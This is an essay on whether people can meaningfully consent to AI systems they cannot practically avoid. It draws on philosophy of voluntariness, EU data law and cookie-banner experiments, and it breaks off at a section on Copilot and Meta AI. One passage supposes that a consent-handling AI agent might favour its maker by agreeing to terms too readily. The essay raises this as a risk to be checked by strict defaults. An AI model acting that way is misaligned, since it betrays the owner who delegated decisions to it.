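# Meaningful consent to AI systems people cannot practically avoid

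## What consent requires, and when a system is practically unavoidable

Consent gives someone permission to do what they would otherwise have no right to do. Surgeons ask for it before they operate, and companies often ask for it before they collect personal data. Old doubts about consent have become more pressing because AI systems are now built into office software, messaging apps and search engines, and used in clinics, shops and hiring. Many people encounter these systems without choosing them, and some could refuse only by giving up something they need. In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, the ethicist Odia Kane (2026) argues that the usual ways of opting out, switching off a setting or abstaining altogether, are not real options. A person who turns off location tracking in a social media app still has it running in a ride-hailing app. Giving up the smartphone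 altogether also means losing some connection to one's community.

A user of such a system operates it or receives its output for her own use. An affected person is someone other than the user whom the system records, judges or depicts, such as a job applicant whose interview a program scores. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system on or for other people, here the employer, which need not be the company that built it. "Deference" can mean either that a system follows its user's wishes or that a person accepts a system's output. Consent bears on both, since a user's wishes may concern someone who never agreed to anything, and a person who does not know that an answer came from an AI system cannot decide how far to rely on it.

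Most dealings between companies and the public rely on notice and consent: the company publishes terms and treats a click, or continued use, as agreement to them. The legal scholar Daniel Solove, in *Murky Consent*, traces the American version to the late 1990s, when websites began to post privacy notices voluntarily and the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, began to pursue firms that broke the promises in them. European Union law requires express consent, meaning agreement by a clear positive act, wherever consent is the legal ground for using someone's data. Much depends on the default, because people who do nothing stay out under an opt-in arrangement but take part under an opt-out one. Companies can also use dark patterns, which are interface designs that steer people towards the option that suits the company. As requests for consent multiply, people pay less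 attention to each one, which Solove calls consent fatigue.

### The conditions of valid consent

In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd (1996) compared consent to magic because a mere nod can create rights for other people and remove barriers to what they may do. Consent, she wrote in a line Solove quotes, "turns a trespass into a dinner party". A. John Simmons (1979) described the mechanism more exactly in *Moral Principles and Political Obligations*, a study of why anyone should obey a state. A person who consents gives someone else a special right to act where normally only she is free to act, and she takes on an obligation not to interfere when the other person uses that right. Because she gives up this exclusive freedom and much of her standing to complain afterwards, an apparent yes has to meet conditions before it counts as consent.

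Consent requires competence. Hurd notes that agreement resulting from youth, insanity or duress may lack moral force. Consent also requires information, though philosophers disagree about how much. *Can AI be Consentful?* (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025) recounts how medical ethics, after the Second World War, came to require doctors to disclose what they propose and check that the patient has understood it. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* sets a lower standard, under which the person must understand that she is giving consent, how to exercise her right to give or refuse it, and what she is being asked to consent to. By that standard, a patient doesn't need to know pharmacology and a user doesn't need to know how a language model works, but someone who doesn't know that a system is present still falls short.

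Consent must also be voluntary, which is the hardest condition to define. It must be specific, covering particular acts for particular purposes, and revocable. Generative AI makes these last two conditions very hard to meet. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who records speech for audiobook narration. A model trained on those recordings could later produce hate speech or a political endorsement in the actor's voice, and nobody could have listed such uses when the actor agreed. If the actor then withdraws consent, the recordings have already shaped the model's parameters. Removing their influence would require fully retraining the model, and even that might not remove all of it.

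Simmons's entry *Consent* (1998) in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that the person must intend to consent, not just appear to, and that what they consent to must be acceptable. Most legal systems, for example, will not enforce an agreement to become a slave, however freely someone made it.

An agreement can satisfy an institution's rules without meeting these conditions. Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp drew this distinction in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). They called it autonomous authorisation when a person who substantially understands a proposal, and is not controlled by others, intentionally authorises someone to carry it out. Effective consent, by contrast, is whatever meets the requirements of the hospital or the legal system. A patient who signs a form she has not understood gives effective consent but does not autonomously authorise the treatment.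 A mature fifteen-year-old may autonomously authorise an operation even though the rules give her signature no effect. Clicking "I agree" reliably produces effective consent, but the recorded time and version number are not evidence that the person autonomously authorised anything.

### A job offer from the only employer in town

Suppose the only employer in a town is a cannery, and it offers a resident a job on a machine that sometimes crushes workers' hands. She can't afford to move, and without wages she will lose her home. If she takes the job, is her choice voluntary?

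The philosopher Serena Olsaretti (2008) argues in *The Concept of Voluntariness* that a choice is not voluntary if a person makes it because she has no acceptable alternative. Whether an alternative is acceptable depends on an objective standard of well-being. By this standard, a party guest who refuses to drink anything but champagne does not lack an acceptable alternative merely because he refuses everything else.

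The word "because" matters in this definition, since whether a choice is voluntary depends on the person's reason for making it. *The Concept of Voluntariness* (Colburn 2008), which develops the account sympathetically, retells two of Olsaretti's cases. Daisy lives in a city surrounded by desert. Nobody would stop her leaving, but she stays because she would die in the desert, so she stays non-voluntarily. Wendy's city has an impassable fence around it, but she stays because she is content there and would do so without the fence. She therefore stays voluntarily, although she is not free to leave. A resident who would have picked the cannery over any other job is in Wendy's position.

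For Colburn, an alternative is unacceptable only if it threatens serious harm to the person, or to people whose well-being she treats as her own, and the loss is more than anyone could reasonably expect her to bear. An option does not become unacceptable just because another is much better. If the resident could have earned somewhat less in a shop, she chose the cannery voluntarily. A false belief can also make a choice non-voluntary. If the shop is hiring but she sincerely believes that nobody is, her choice is non-voluntary, like that of Colburn's bank manager, who opens the safe for a robber without knowing that his gun is empty.

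Robert Nozick gave the opposite answer about the cannery in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). On his view, limits on a person's options make her choice non-voluntary only if other people imposed those limits by doing something they had no right to do. The resident therefore chooses voluntarily if the cannery has no rivals because none ever came, however bleak her alternative, but not if the cannery burned its rival down. Alan Wertheimer argued in *Coercion* (1987) that a proposal coerces when it leaves the person no reasonable choice and is also wrongful to make. Wrongful proposals usually leave her worse off than she is entitled to be if she refuses. Paid work she had no prior claim to is thus an offer, while a threat to have her evicted unless she signs is coercion. Wertheimer thought that a very low wage might exploit her but that an exploited person can still give valid consent, so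 on his account scarcity alone never voids an agreement.

Both accounts face objections. Nozick's test seems to imply, as G. A. Cohen objected, that a justly convicted murderer is not forced to stay in prison, because the state has the right to keep him there. Olsaretti (1998), in *Freedom, Force and Choice*, also criticised Nozick for building a moral judgement into his definition of voluntariness and then using that definition to defend free markets. Wysocki (2020), in *Problems With the Notion of Freedom and Voluntariness in Right Libertarianism*, likewise concludes that rights alone cannot support that defence. Against Olsaretti, Anthony de Jasay, in *Trying the Free Market. Part II. Unacceptable*, objects that her account allows someone to be forced when nobody is forcing him, and so puts a worker who must accept any wage in the same category as a man with a gun to his head. Wertheimer's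 counterexample is harder to answer. A patient with a gangrenous leg who agrees to an amputation because he will otherwise die has no acceptable alternative, yet the surgeon plainly has his consent.

The amputation case is a weaker objection to Olsaretti's account than it seems, because Olsaretti offers the account as a condition on holding people liable for the costs of their choices, not on whether the other party may go ahead. The surgeon may operate, but it does not follow that the patient must bear the cost of a careless operation just because he agreed to it. Likewise, the cannery may employ the resident, but when the machine crushes her hand, the cannery cannot defend itself by saying that she accepted the risk. The two views therefore conflict less than they first appear to, since Nozick and Wertheimer are mostly asking whether the other party did wrong, while Olsaretti is asking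 who should bear the consequences.

The difference is large for AI. Suppose a woman's relatives, her landlord and her child's school all use a messaging app, and its owner adds an AI system that reads messages. On Olsaretti's account, if she stays only because leaving would cut her off from all of them, she has not accepted the AI voluntarily, even if the company has done nothing wrong. A neighbour who likes the feature has accepted it voluntarily. Their clicks look identical, so the company cannot tell from its records whose agreement was voluntary. On Nozick's account, both agreed voluntarily, because the app became hard to leave through the free choices of millions of other people, and only a violation of rights by the company would change that. Wertheimer's test depends on what she was entitled to beforehand. If the company had promised her the app without the AI, its new terms threaten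 her with a loss; otherwise, they are an offer she may dislike. Her entitlement depends on contract and competition law, and a company with good lawyers will usually have kept its promises vague.

A system is practically unavoidable for a person if she can avoid it only by giving up something she cannot reasonably be expected to give up. Inconvenience alone does not make a system unavoidable. Unavoidability depends on her situation, but voluntariness also depends on her reasons, so someone who is content to use an unavoidable system can still consent to it voluntarily. Colburn holds that a long-term choice is non-voluntary only if its immediate part is non-voluntary. On this view, a drinker who gives up alcohol to avoid an early death does so voluntarily, because one more drink would be unlikely to kill him. Similarly, a day without the messaging app is a small loss, so each day's use might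 count as voluntary even though a life without it would be a serious loss. This seems wrong for services whose value lies in being reachable over years, and it is a reason to assess the loss from refusing over the whole period for which a person would have to keep refusing.

### Continued use as agreement

Philosophers debated whether staying in a place amounts to consent long before software existed. John Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there or even travels its roads tacitly consents to its government. David Hume replied in *Of the Original Contract* that a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages has no free choice to leave. He said we might as well claim that a man consents to a captain's authority by remaining on a ship, though he "was carried on board while asleep" and could leave only by leaping into the ocean and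 drowning.

Hume also argued that tacit consent is possible only where a person believes that the matter depends on her choice, and that people born under a government generally don't believe this. His best example of tacit consent was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws. Someone who picks a new AI product after reading what it does resembles the foreigner. Someone whose word processor acquired an AI system in an overnight update is more like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and can leave only by jumping into the ocean, although leaving may be easier for her, to a degree that varies from case to case.

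Simmons accepted that silence can be real consent and set out when. A chairman tells his board that next week's meeting will move from Thursday to Tuesday at eight and asks for objections. Nobody speaks, and all of them have consented. Simmons drew five conditions from the case:

1. It is clear that the situation calls for consent, and the person is aware of this.
2. There is a definite and reasonable period for objecting, and the person knows how to object.
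3. She knows when that period ends.
4. The means of objecting are reasonable and reasonably easy.
5. Objecting does not have extremely detrimental consequences for her.

The board members' silence would count as consent even if they were nervous of the chairman or afraid of losing a lift to the station, but not if they could dissent only by cutting off an arm, or by resigning and forfeiting their benefits.

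Suppose a software company emails its customers that an AI system will process their documents from the first of next month, and that continued use means acceptance. The date meets Simmons's third condition for customers who read the email. The first condition fails for those who didn't, so their continued use isn't consent. If customers can object only by closing their accounts, the second condition is met in name only. The fourth and fifth are in doubt, because closing an account that holds ten years of work is difficult and may do the customer serious harm. A visible switch that turns the AI off without losing anything else would change this conclusion for customers who know about it. A customer who has read the email and could move to a rival in an afternoon, but doesn't bother to, has consented under Simmons's conditions.

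Companies may argue that people who enjoy a service ought to accept the terms that fund it. Simmons's account places this argument outside consent. He distinguishes a sign of consent, which is an act that expresses an intention to consent, from an act that merely "implies" consent. Someone who joins a baseball game may be bound by the umpire's decisions without having agreed to them, because she is taking advantage of an established scheme. If users owe a company something on this ground, they owe it as a matter of fairness, so the company has to show that its terms are fair and cannot just point to an agreement.

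Two replies to Simmons somewhat favour the companies. Joseph Raz thought it too strict to require an intention to take on a duty. In an example reported in *Joseph Raz’s criticisms of Simmons’ definition of consent*, a visitor enters a park only to enjoy it, under notice that all who enter must keep its rules. Raz requires only that a person believe her act will change what another may do and that observers will understand it that way. Michael Davis (2017), in *Locke, Simmons, and Consent*, reads Locke's tacit consent as a presumption of actual consent that evidence can rebut. Neither reply is enough to establish consent to the overnight update. A customer who never saw the notice lacks the belief Raz requires, and proof that she did not know or could not leave would rebut Davis's presumption. Solove holds that inaction signifies nothing at all, given how few people read the notices.

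### "Freely given" consent in EU law

The most developed legal version of these ideas is the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016). It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action, so continued use does not count as agreement. Under Article 7, a person may withdraw consent at any time, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Anyone assessing whether consent was free must take "utmost account" of whether a company made its service conditional on consent to data processing that the service does not need.

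The recitals, which explain the articles, clarify what "freely given" means. Under Recital 42, reproduced in ISW Legal's *GDPR Recitals*, consent is not free if the person has "no genuine or free choice" or cannot refuse or withdraw consent "without detriment". Under Recital 43, in VeraSafe's *Recital 43 Freely given consent*, consent should not serve as the legal ground where there is a clear imbalance between the parties, particularly where one is a public authority.

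In some respects this is stricter than Olsaretti's test. Detriment is a lower threshold than serious harm to well-being. Olsaretti would count any acceptable alternative, but the EU's data protection authorities look only at the service in question. According to a summary of their 2020 guidelines by datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, a company cannot defend a forced consent by pointing to an equivalent service elsewhere on the market. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB, 2024), in which those authorities sit, came close to the idea of practical unavoidability in an opinion on platforms that ask users to accept tracking or pay. It found that exclusion from a service may itself be a detriment, especially where the service has a prominent role.

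However, the definition applies only where a company relies on consent, which is one of six legal grounds for using personal data. Another is the company's "legitimate interest", which requires no agreement. AI developers already often rely on it for training, and this use has been legally contentious. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) reports that on 21 October 2026 member state governments agreed a negotiating position that would write legitimate interest into the GDPR as a ground for developing and operating AI systems. The change is not yet law, and the European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027. If it passes, the EU's demanding definition of consent will remain but will apply to AI less often.

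### Four questions

Whether a person's agreement to an AI system can carry moral weight depends largely on the answers to four questions.

Whether consent is meaningful depends partly on what a person would lose by refusing, which may be money or time, or a job, a course of treatment or contact with other people. A person can still consent if refusing means losing a lift to the station, but not if it means losing their livelihood. People will disagree about many cases in between, where the same refusal may be trivial for one person and ruinous for another.

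Meaningful consent depends partly on whether people have an equivalent option without AI, because a right to refuse is worth little if the only other choice is to go without. An equivalent would serve the same purpose at about the same price and with about the same delay. For example, a job applicant could have an interview with a human recruiter in the same week, or a customer could use the same software with the AI switched off.

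To consent to an AI system, a person must be able to know it is there. Users can miss it when its output looks like any other text on the page, and affected persons can miss it altogether because nobody has shown them a screen. A person who doesn't know the AI is there can neither agree nor refuse, so what she would lose by refusing is irrelevant.

Other people's choices can expose someone to an AI system she has tried to avoid. She may turn off every AI feature on her own devices and still talk to a friend, a colleague or a doctor who has turned one on. By Simmons's definition, consent grants rights only over what the consenter is normally free to control, so a friend's agreement covers only the friend's half of the conversation.

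## Cookie banners and the limits of mass consent requests

A cookie is a small file that a website stores on a visitor's device. Some cookies record what is in a shopping basket, while others let advertising companies follow the visitor from site to site. EU law allows tracking cookies only with the visitor's prior consent, and since 2018 that consent has had to meet the GDPR's standard. Websites responded by requesting consent through cookie banners, where visitors accept or refuse tracking. Many Europeans have now answered hundreds of these requests, making banners the largest test so far of asking everyone for consent.

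Cookie banners are a fairly easy test of consent. A banner tells people that they are being tracked, and they can usually refuse with a click or two, without losing a job or contact with their relatives. If consent fails under these conditions, it will probably work even less well for AI systems that people can't see or can't refuse without such losses.

### Privacy self-management

Five years before the GDPR applied, Solove (2013) explained in *Privacy Self-Management and the Consent Dilemma* why he expected such requests to fail. He used "privacy self-management" for an approach in which the law gives people rights over their information and leaves them to weigh the costs and benefits of each use. The law takes no position on whether a use is good or bad, because consent makes almost any use legitimate. Solove thought that every system of privacy law needs some self-management, but that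 lawmakers were relying on it for far more than it could do.

Solove divided the problems with relying on individual consent to protect privacy into two groups. The cognitive problems concern people's ability to make a good decision. People don't read privacy notices, or they read them with mistaken beliefs about what the law already guarantees, and few have the expertise to judge the risks. Simpler notices help less than one would hope because, as Solove argues in a later article, a notice short enough for people to read leaves out most of what they would need to know.

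The structural problems would remain even if everyone were rational and well informed. One is scale, since far more organisations collect data than anyone could deal with separately. Express consent makes this worse because the GDPR requires it for each kind of processing, which multiplies the requests. Another is aggregation. A woman's pharmacy visit, a change in her grocery order and her search for a larger flat may each reveal little, but a company that holds all three records may correctly guess that she is pregnant. She never got to decide whether to reveal the pregnancy. A third problem is later harm, because nobody can weigh the possible harm of disclosing something without knowing who will use it afterwards and for what.

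In a comment on the Schneier on Security blog post *The Problems with Managing Privacy by Asking and Giving Consent* (2013), a reader named Patrick Cahalan said he had paid a mobile phone company a $200 deposit to avoid giving it his social security number. Four years later, after the company had merged with another, its website prompted him for the last four digits of the number and accepted them. The company had obtained the number from someone else. Cahalan had understood the original request and paid to refuse it, so better information would not have helped him.

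Clearer wording and fairer buttons might ease the cognitive problems, but easing the structural ones would require giving people fewer decisions or having someone else make decisions for them.

### Why reading the terms rarely pays

*The Cost of Reading Privacy Policies*, by McDonald and Cranor, gives the standard estimate of how much time self-management would take, using American data from 2008 and earlier. They counted the words in the privacy policies of 75 of the most popular websites. The policies ranged from 144 to 7,669 words, with a median of 2,514, which takes about ten minutes to read at 250 words a minute. They also timed 212 people who skimmed one of six policies to answer questions about it, and removed 44 outliers. Finding the company's street address, which was near the end of every policy, took about six minutes.

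They then multiplied reading time by the number of different sites an average American visited in a year, which they estimated at 1,462. Reading every policy once would take 244 hours a year, or 40 minutes a day, when people spent about 72 minutes a day online. Skimming would take 154 hours. They valued the reading time at $781 billion a year for the whole country, compared with about $21 billion for all online advertising in 2007. The number of sites is the weakest part of the estimate, because they had to extrapolate it from weekly and monthly figures. Their closing section gives 201 hours instead of 244. But even half of either figure is more time than almost anyone would spend.

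A small calculation shows why skipping the policy is usually rational. McDonald and Cranor value an hour of leisure at a quarter of the average wage, or $4.48, so ten minutes cost a reader at home about 75 cents. Reading is worth it only if

*q* × *B* > $0.75,

where *q* is the chance that what she reads will change what she does, and *B* is how much the change saves her. Suppose that one policy in fifty contains a term bad enough to make her leave the site, and that leaving saves her $20. The expected benefit of reading is 40 cents, so she loses 35 cents each time she reads a policy. Over 1,462 sites she would spend about $1,090 worth of time to save about $585.

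These values of *q* and *B* are invented, and for a bank or a genetic testing company *B* could easily be large enough to justify ten minutes of reading. But *q* depends on whether she has an alternative. If she will use a service whatever its policy says, because her employer or her family uses it, then *q* is zero and reading the policy cannot improve her decision. The harder a system is to avoid, the less reason people have to read its terms.

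In *The Biggest Lie on the Internet* (2020), Jonathan Obar and Anne Oeldorf-Hirsch asked 543 university students to sign up for NameDrop, a fictitious social network. Its privacy policy would have taken about 30 minutes to read and its terms of service about 15. Three quarters of the students skipped the privacy policy through a "quick join" button, and those who opened it spent an average of 73 seconds on it. Students spent an average of 51 seconds on the terms of service, and 93% agreed to them. The terms said that NameDrop would share users' data with the National Security Agency and with employers, and that users would pay for the service by handing over their first-born child. Almost all the students (98%) missed these clauses. Students in a university study may reasonably assume that the university has checked what it asks them to sign, so the result probably overstates how careless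 people are with their own accounts, but it does show that a recorded "I agree" is weak evidence that a person knows what the terms say.

Cookie banners shorten the text to a few lines, but people still pay them little attention. *Senseful Consense* (Bećirović, Dao et al., 2026) cites a 2023 industry analysis in which 68% of visitors closed or ignored the banner, 25.4% accepted everything, 5.3% refused everything and 0.4% opened the detailed settings. It also cites a 2024 German survey in which 33% of respondents said they customise their choices. The samples differ and the industry figures were not peer reviewed, but such a large gap suggests that many people remember being more careful than they were.

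### Experiments on banner design

Christine Utz and colleagues, in *(Un)informed Consent* (2019), ran three field experiments on more than 80,000 visitors to a German website, who did not know they were taking part. Visitors were more likely to respond to a banner in the lower left of the screen than to one at the top. More accepted tracking when the banner offered a yes or no than when they had to allow each category or company separately. Highlighted buttons and preselected boxes also had a large effect. The researchers estimated that if banners left every box unticked, as data protection by default requires, fewer than 0.1% of visitors would actively agree to third-party cookies.

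In *Dark Patterns after the GDPR* (2020), Midas Nouwens and colleagues examined 680 banners on popular British websites and found that only 11.8% met minimal requirements based on their reading of European law. They then tested different designs on 40 people browsing the web. Moving the refuse button off the first page raised acceptance by 22 to 23 percentage points, and putting more detailed choices on the first page lowered it by 8 to 20 points. Whether the banner blocked the page made no difference. The sample was small, so the exact sizes of these effects are uncertain, but their direction agrees with the much larger German study.

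Graßl, Schraffenberger and colleagues (2021), in *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests*, got a more puzzling result. They recruited 228 people in the United Kingdom and told them that the study was about first impressions of news websites. Each participant visited eight invented sites, and each site opened with a cookie banner. The researchers varied three features:

- On some banners, "Agree" was already selected.
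- On some, "Agree" was blue.
- On some, "Manage options" took the place of "Do Not Agree", so that refusing took an extra step.

The eight banners covered every combination of these features, including none. Participants lost nothing by refusing because the site opened either way, and the banners mentioned no benefit from accepting.

Participants accepted in 93.8% of cases. None of the three features had a clear effect, and only 4% of participants changed their answer from one site to another. Most people accepted even on the plain banner. Participants said afterwards they had read the text completely in 10% of cases, skimmed it in 50% and not read it in 40%.

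In a second experiment, with 255 new participants, the researchers reversed the three features so they favoured refusal, and called the result "bright patterns". Acceptance fell to 53.2%, and 36% of participants changed their answer between sites. Preselecting "Do Not Agree" doubled the odds of refusal, hiding "Agree" behind "Manage options" multiplied them by about two and a half, and colour again made no difference.

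In both experiments, people also reported slightly more control over their data when the banner hid one of the options. The researchers suspect that the words "Manage options" suggest control. If they are right, a company could make people feel more in control by making a choice harder to reach, so surveys of how much control users feel are poor evidence that users have control.

### Manipulation, habit and indifference

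People might accept cookies because the banner's design pushes them to, because they press the same button every time out of habit, or because they don't care which button they press. Each explanation predicts different behavior when the design changes.

In Graßl and colleagues' first experiment, people accepted a plain cookie banner about as readily as manipulative ones, which suggests that manipulation at the moment of choice did not explain their acceptance. Field studies do show strong effects of design. The two results are compatible because a nudge towards accepting can have little effect when nearly everyone already accepts. More people refused in the study by Nouwens and colleagues, so hiding the refuse button could still change many answers.

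Pure indifference does not explain the choices on the plain banner well either. Someone who doesn't care and sees two equally easy options should choose each of them fairly often, but people overwhelmingly chose "Agree", which looks like habit. However, Graßl and colleagues point out that "Agree" was on the right, nearer to the "Continue" button, so an indifferent person in a hurry might have picked it for that reason. An experiment that swapped the two positions could settle this, but they did not run one.

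The second experiment cannot separate habit from indifference. Someone who presses the usual button without looking will end up refusing when the design changes what that button does, and someone who doesn't care will take the quickest route. The results do count heavily against the idea that people accepted in the first experiment because they wanted tracking, since people with a firm preference for tracking should still accept it despite a preselected button. Participants in the second experiment also misremembered 15.3% of their answers, compared with 2.6% in the first, which suggests that some of them refused without noticing.

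Indifference does not fully explain participants' choices. Those who worried more about privacy were less likely to accept, while those who scored higher on a scale of privacy fatigue, meaning weariness with privacy decisions, were more likely to accept. The fatigue finding fits Solove's account of consent fatigue, but it is only a correlation. None of these experiments varied how many requests a person had already faced, so the evidence that repetition itself reduces attention is more indirect than the popularity of the term "consent fatigue" suggests.

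Graßl and colleagues suggest that years of dark patterns, and of sites that admitted only visitors who accepted, taught people to press "Agree" out of habit, even where nothing now pushes them to. If so, manipulation still explains the behaviour indirectly, and a ban on dark patterns might take years to change what people do. Even a company that designs an honest banner today would collect agreement that other companies' banners had trained people to give.

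People who refused because the bright patterns preselected "Do Not Agree" had considered the matter no more than those who accepted everything, which is awkward for anyone who likes the patterns' result. However, the two answers don't need the same justification, because only acceptance changes what the company may do. Someone who refuses without thinking may lose a discount or a better service, which is a real loss, but she hasn't given the company any new permission.

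### Better banners and stricter enforcement

Defenders of consent can reply that nobody has tried it properly. Companies that profit when people agree designed most of the banners, regulators acted slowly, and people had few tools that could answer consent requests on their behalf. On this view, banners failed because they were a bad way of asking, so their failure does not discredit consent itself. The reply deserves a serious test because doing without consent has drawbacks too. As Solove accepts, some people want to trade their data for discounts or free services, and they could not do so if the government decided every use in advance.

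Plain language is the most obvious improvement. Bećirović and colleagues rewrote the descriptions of the eleven standard purposes that the online advertising industry uses in its banners, such as "create profiles for personalised advertising". One readability formula rated the original description of that purpose at third-year university level and the new version at seventh-grade level, or about age twelve. The researchers then used an AI model to identify which purposes the banners on 181 websites referred to, so that they could substitute the new wording.

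They measured readability with formulas and software, which does not show whether readers understood more. They also found that plain wording could not restore information that a banner had left out. Many banners used phrases such as "assist in our marketing efforts", which could mean several things. The new plain-language descriptions of all eleven purposes run to nearly 900 words, or about three and a half minutes of reading, and the reader would need to spend that time again on any site that described its purposes differently. This is Solove's dilemma between complexity and simplicity, which better writing can ease but not remove.

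Companies could also make refusal easier to reach. Guo and Wei (2026), in *The Privacy Placebo*, measured how much effort a banner demands before a visitor can do anything other than accept. Their score is

PSI = α(*D*/*vh*) + β*T* + γ*F* + δ*H*,

where *D*/*vh* is the distance scrolled in screen heights, *T* is the delay in seconds, *F* is the number of times that keyboard navigation goes round in a circle, and *H* is the number of hidden controls that the visitor must open. The four weights are normally all one. Adding seconds to screen heights is a convention, as Guo and Wei acknowledge, and the score describes interfaces, not how people experience them.

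The researchers scored cookie banners on 500 websites, on desktop and mobile layouts, with a pointer and with a keyboard. The median score was 2.1 for a pointer on a desktop and 3.5 for a keyboard on a mobile layout, so people who cannot use a pointer face extra work. Only 84 of the 500 sites had banners that immediately offered an alternative to accepting. Those banners had a median score of 1.1, compared with 4.2 for banners that led visitors through several steps.

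For people using a pointer on a desktop, the typical burden was less than one screen of scrolling, under a second of delay and one hidden control. That is trivial at a single site, but it adds up because people encounter banners repeatedly, and improving each banner does not reduce the number of banners.

Enforcement has had mixed results. For *When the Abyss Looks Back*, Singh, Jin and Kim (2026) built a program that finds cookie banners and checks them for 19 dark patterns. Between January and October 2025, they ran it on 14,000 websites, including 2,000 from the EU, where it found 838 banners. Of these, 61% either required more clicks to refuse than to accept or offered no way to refuse. The program found no way to withdraw consent on 42%, and 8% charged visitors who refused. In 44% of cases, the site set cookies before the visitor made a choice, and in 23%, cookies remained after the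 visitor refused.

Some of these figures should be read with caution. The test for cookies after a refusal may count cookies that a site needs to work, which the law allows without consent. Singh and colleagues report that withdrawal was difficult on 57% of the EU banners, but their count, 275 of 838, is 33%. They also report finding no banners with a highlighted "accept" button, but their discussion of particular banner suppliers contradicts this. The finding that cookies were set before users made any choice is still hard to dismiss. Singh and colleagues note that this happened after more than seven years of the GDPR and large fines against Google and Facebook. They credit fines with ending banners whose only button was "accept", but found that companies had moved to less obvious methods.

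Stricter enforcement could fix much of this and would be worthwhile, since a site that tracks people who refused does not respect consent at all. But there is a limit to what enforcement could achieve. In the first experiment by Graßl and colleagues, most people accepted a banner that had none of the tested dark patterns. The researchers doubted that banning dark patterns would be enough and recommended asking people less often, for example through a single browser setting.

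### Letting the browser answer

The idea of browsers handling privacy choices is older than cookie banners. McDonald and Cranor describe the Platform for Privacy Preferences, a standard under which websites published their policies in a form that software could read and compare with the user's wishes. Popular browsers supported it, but most users never learned that it existed. Later browsers could send a "Do Not Track" signal, which most websites ignored because no law made them obey it. In 2017 the European Parliament backed a rule that would have made such signals binding, as part of a new ePrivacy Regulation. EU governments could not agree on the regulation, and in 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal.

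California has gone further by requiring businesses covered by its privacy law to treat signals such as Global Privacy Control as valid requests not to sell or share a person's data. A browser sends the signal automatically to each site it visits. Firefox offered Global Privacy Control in 2025, but Chrome and Safari, the two most popular browsers, did not. From 1 January 2027, the California Opt Me Out Act, signed in October 2025, will require every browser to include a setting that sends such a signal.

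The EU may follow. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to digital law that would require websites to let people refuse cookies with a single click and to wait at least six months before asking again. Websites would also have to respect choices that a browser sends automatically, although media companies would be exempt. The proposed change on legitimate interest is part of the same package. As of early December 2026, neither that change nor the cookie rules are law.

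A binding browser signal handles scale better than any banner could, because one decision replaces hundreds. But it works much better for refusal than for consent. A person can refuse all tracking without knowing who wants to track her or why, since she grants nothing by refusing, so a general refusal deserves full respect. She cannot give specific and informed consent to companies she has never heard of by choosing "allow everything" once, which makes that choice about as doubtful as the banner clicks it would replace.

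California's signal is also an opt-out, so people who never find the setting are still included, and research on default settings in other products suggests there will be many of them. The signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so a company that uses its own customers' messages or documents to run an AI system can honour it fully and continue using them that way.

### Software that consents for its owner

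Software could also decide case by case. In 2013 Julien Couvreur, another reader commenting on Schneier on Security, proposed that people delegate privacy decisions in bulk to an organisation they trust, much as ad-blocker users rely on lists that others maintain. Browser extensions already fill in cookie banners according to preferences the user sets once. An AI agent could in principle also read the full terms, compare them with its owner's wishes, and accept some uses while refusing others.

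Delegation does not in itself make consent invalid. People consent through lawyers and relatives who hold a power of attorney. Validity then depends on the authority the owner gave the agent. She needs to understand roughly what it may agree to, and be able to check what it has done and dismiss it. Making one considered decision about an agent instead of 1,462 careless ones about websites is probably the best answer anyone has proposed to the problem of scale.

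Whether software can carry out such instructions is partly a technical question. When Bećirović and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, a model from 2025, on the banners of fifteen websites, its list of purposes exactly matched a human reader's on nine. Where banners mentioned personalised advertising, the model assumed that the company built profiles, which was a reasonable guess. Guo and Wei's simpler script had trouble reaching the choices. Excluding attempts in which it reported no banner, it failed to produce a usable result in 389 of 1,716 (23%), because of blocked frames, delays, ambiguous labels and similar obstacles. Current AI models would do better on both tasks, but no model can extract information that a banner doesn't contain. An agent given a vague request can refuse or guess, and if it guesses yes, the company receives an agreement that neither the owner nor the agent understood.

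Cameron (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence and Consent*, summarises an academic article on the ethics of automating consent. The article considers machines that notify people for the company and machines that choose and communicate consent for the person. According to the article, either might improve on take-it-or-leave-it notices, but AI systems draw unforeseen connections between pieces of information and find new uses for them. This is Solove's problem of later harm, and an agent that reads every word of the terms is no better able to solve it. The article therefore calls for consent to continue as a relationship, with people able to respond as the uses of their data change. An agent could help by watching for changes and withdrawing consent, if the company offers a way to withdraw.

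The agent may also favor its maker over its owner. A company that makes both the agent and the services it deals with may gain when the agent consents too readily, and the owner would have trouble noticing because she delegated the decisions to avoid examining them. Strict defaults would help. If the agent may refuse requests on its own but must ask before accepting anything outside clear instructions, it can do little harm by mistake, although the owner would again face some of the requests she wanted to escape.

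An agent also cannot supply options that don't exist. If an employer or a school requires a service and the service requires agreement, the agent can explain the terms, but its owner still has to accept them. Many agents refusing the same term together might put pressure on a company, but that would be collective bargaining, which is closer to the proposals for consent assemblies than to individual choice. An agent can also answer only the requests it receives. Cameron reports that sensors and connected devices collect data about people who have no direct relationship with whoever runs them. For example, a visitor whose voice reaches a friend's smart speaker gets no request that her agent could refuse.

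## Copilot in Microsoft 365 and Meta AI in WhatsApp

Companies have also added AI assistants to products that people already depended on, often without sending a request that a person or her agent could refuse. Microsoft 365 is a subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and online storage. In October 2024 Microsoft added its assistant, Copilot, to the home plans in Australia and raised their price. Meta, which owns WhatsApp, added its assistant, Meta AI, to the app in Europe in March 2025, free of charge. Someone who leaves Microsoft 365 has to move her documents and learn other tools, while leaving WhatsApp may mean losing touch with the people who stay. Regulators have mostly used consumer law against Microsoft and competition law against Meta.

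### An Australian subscriber's renewal

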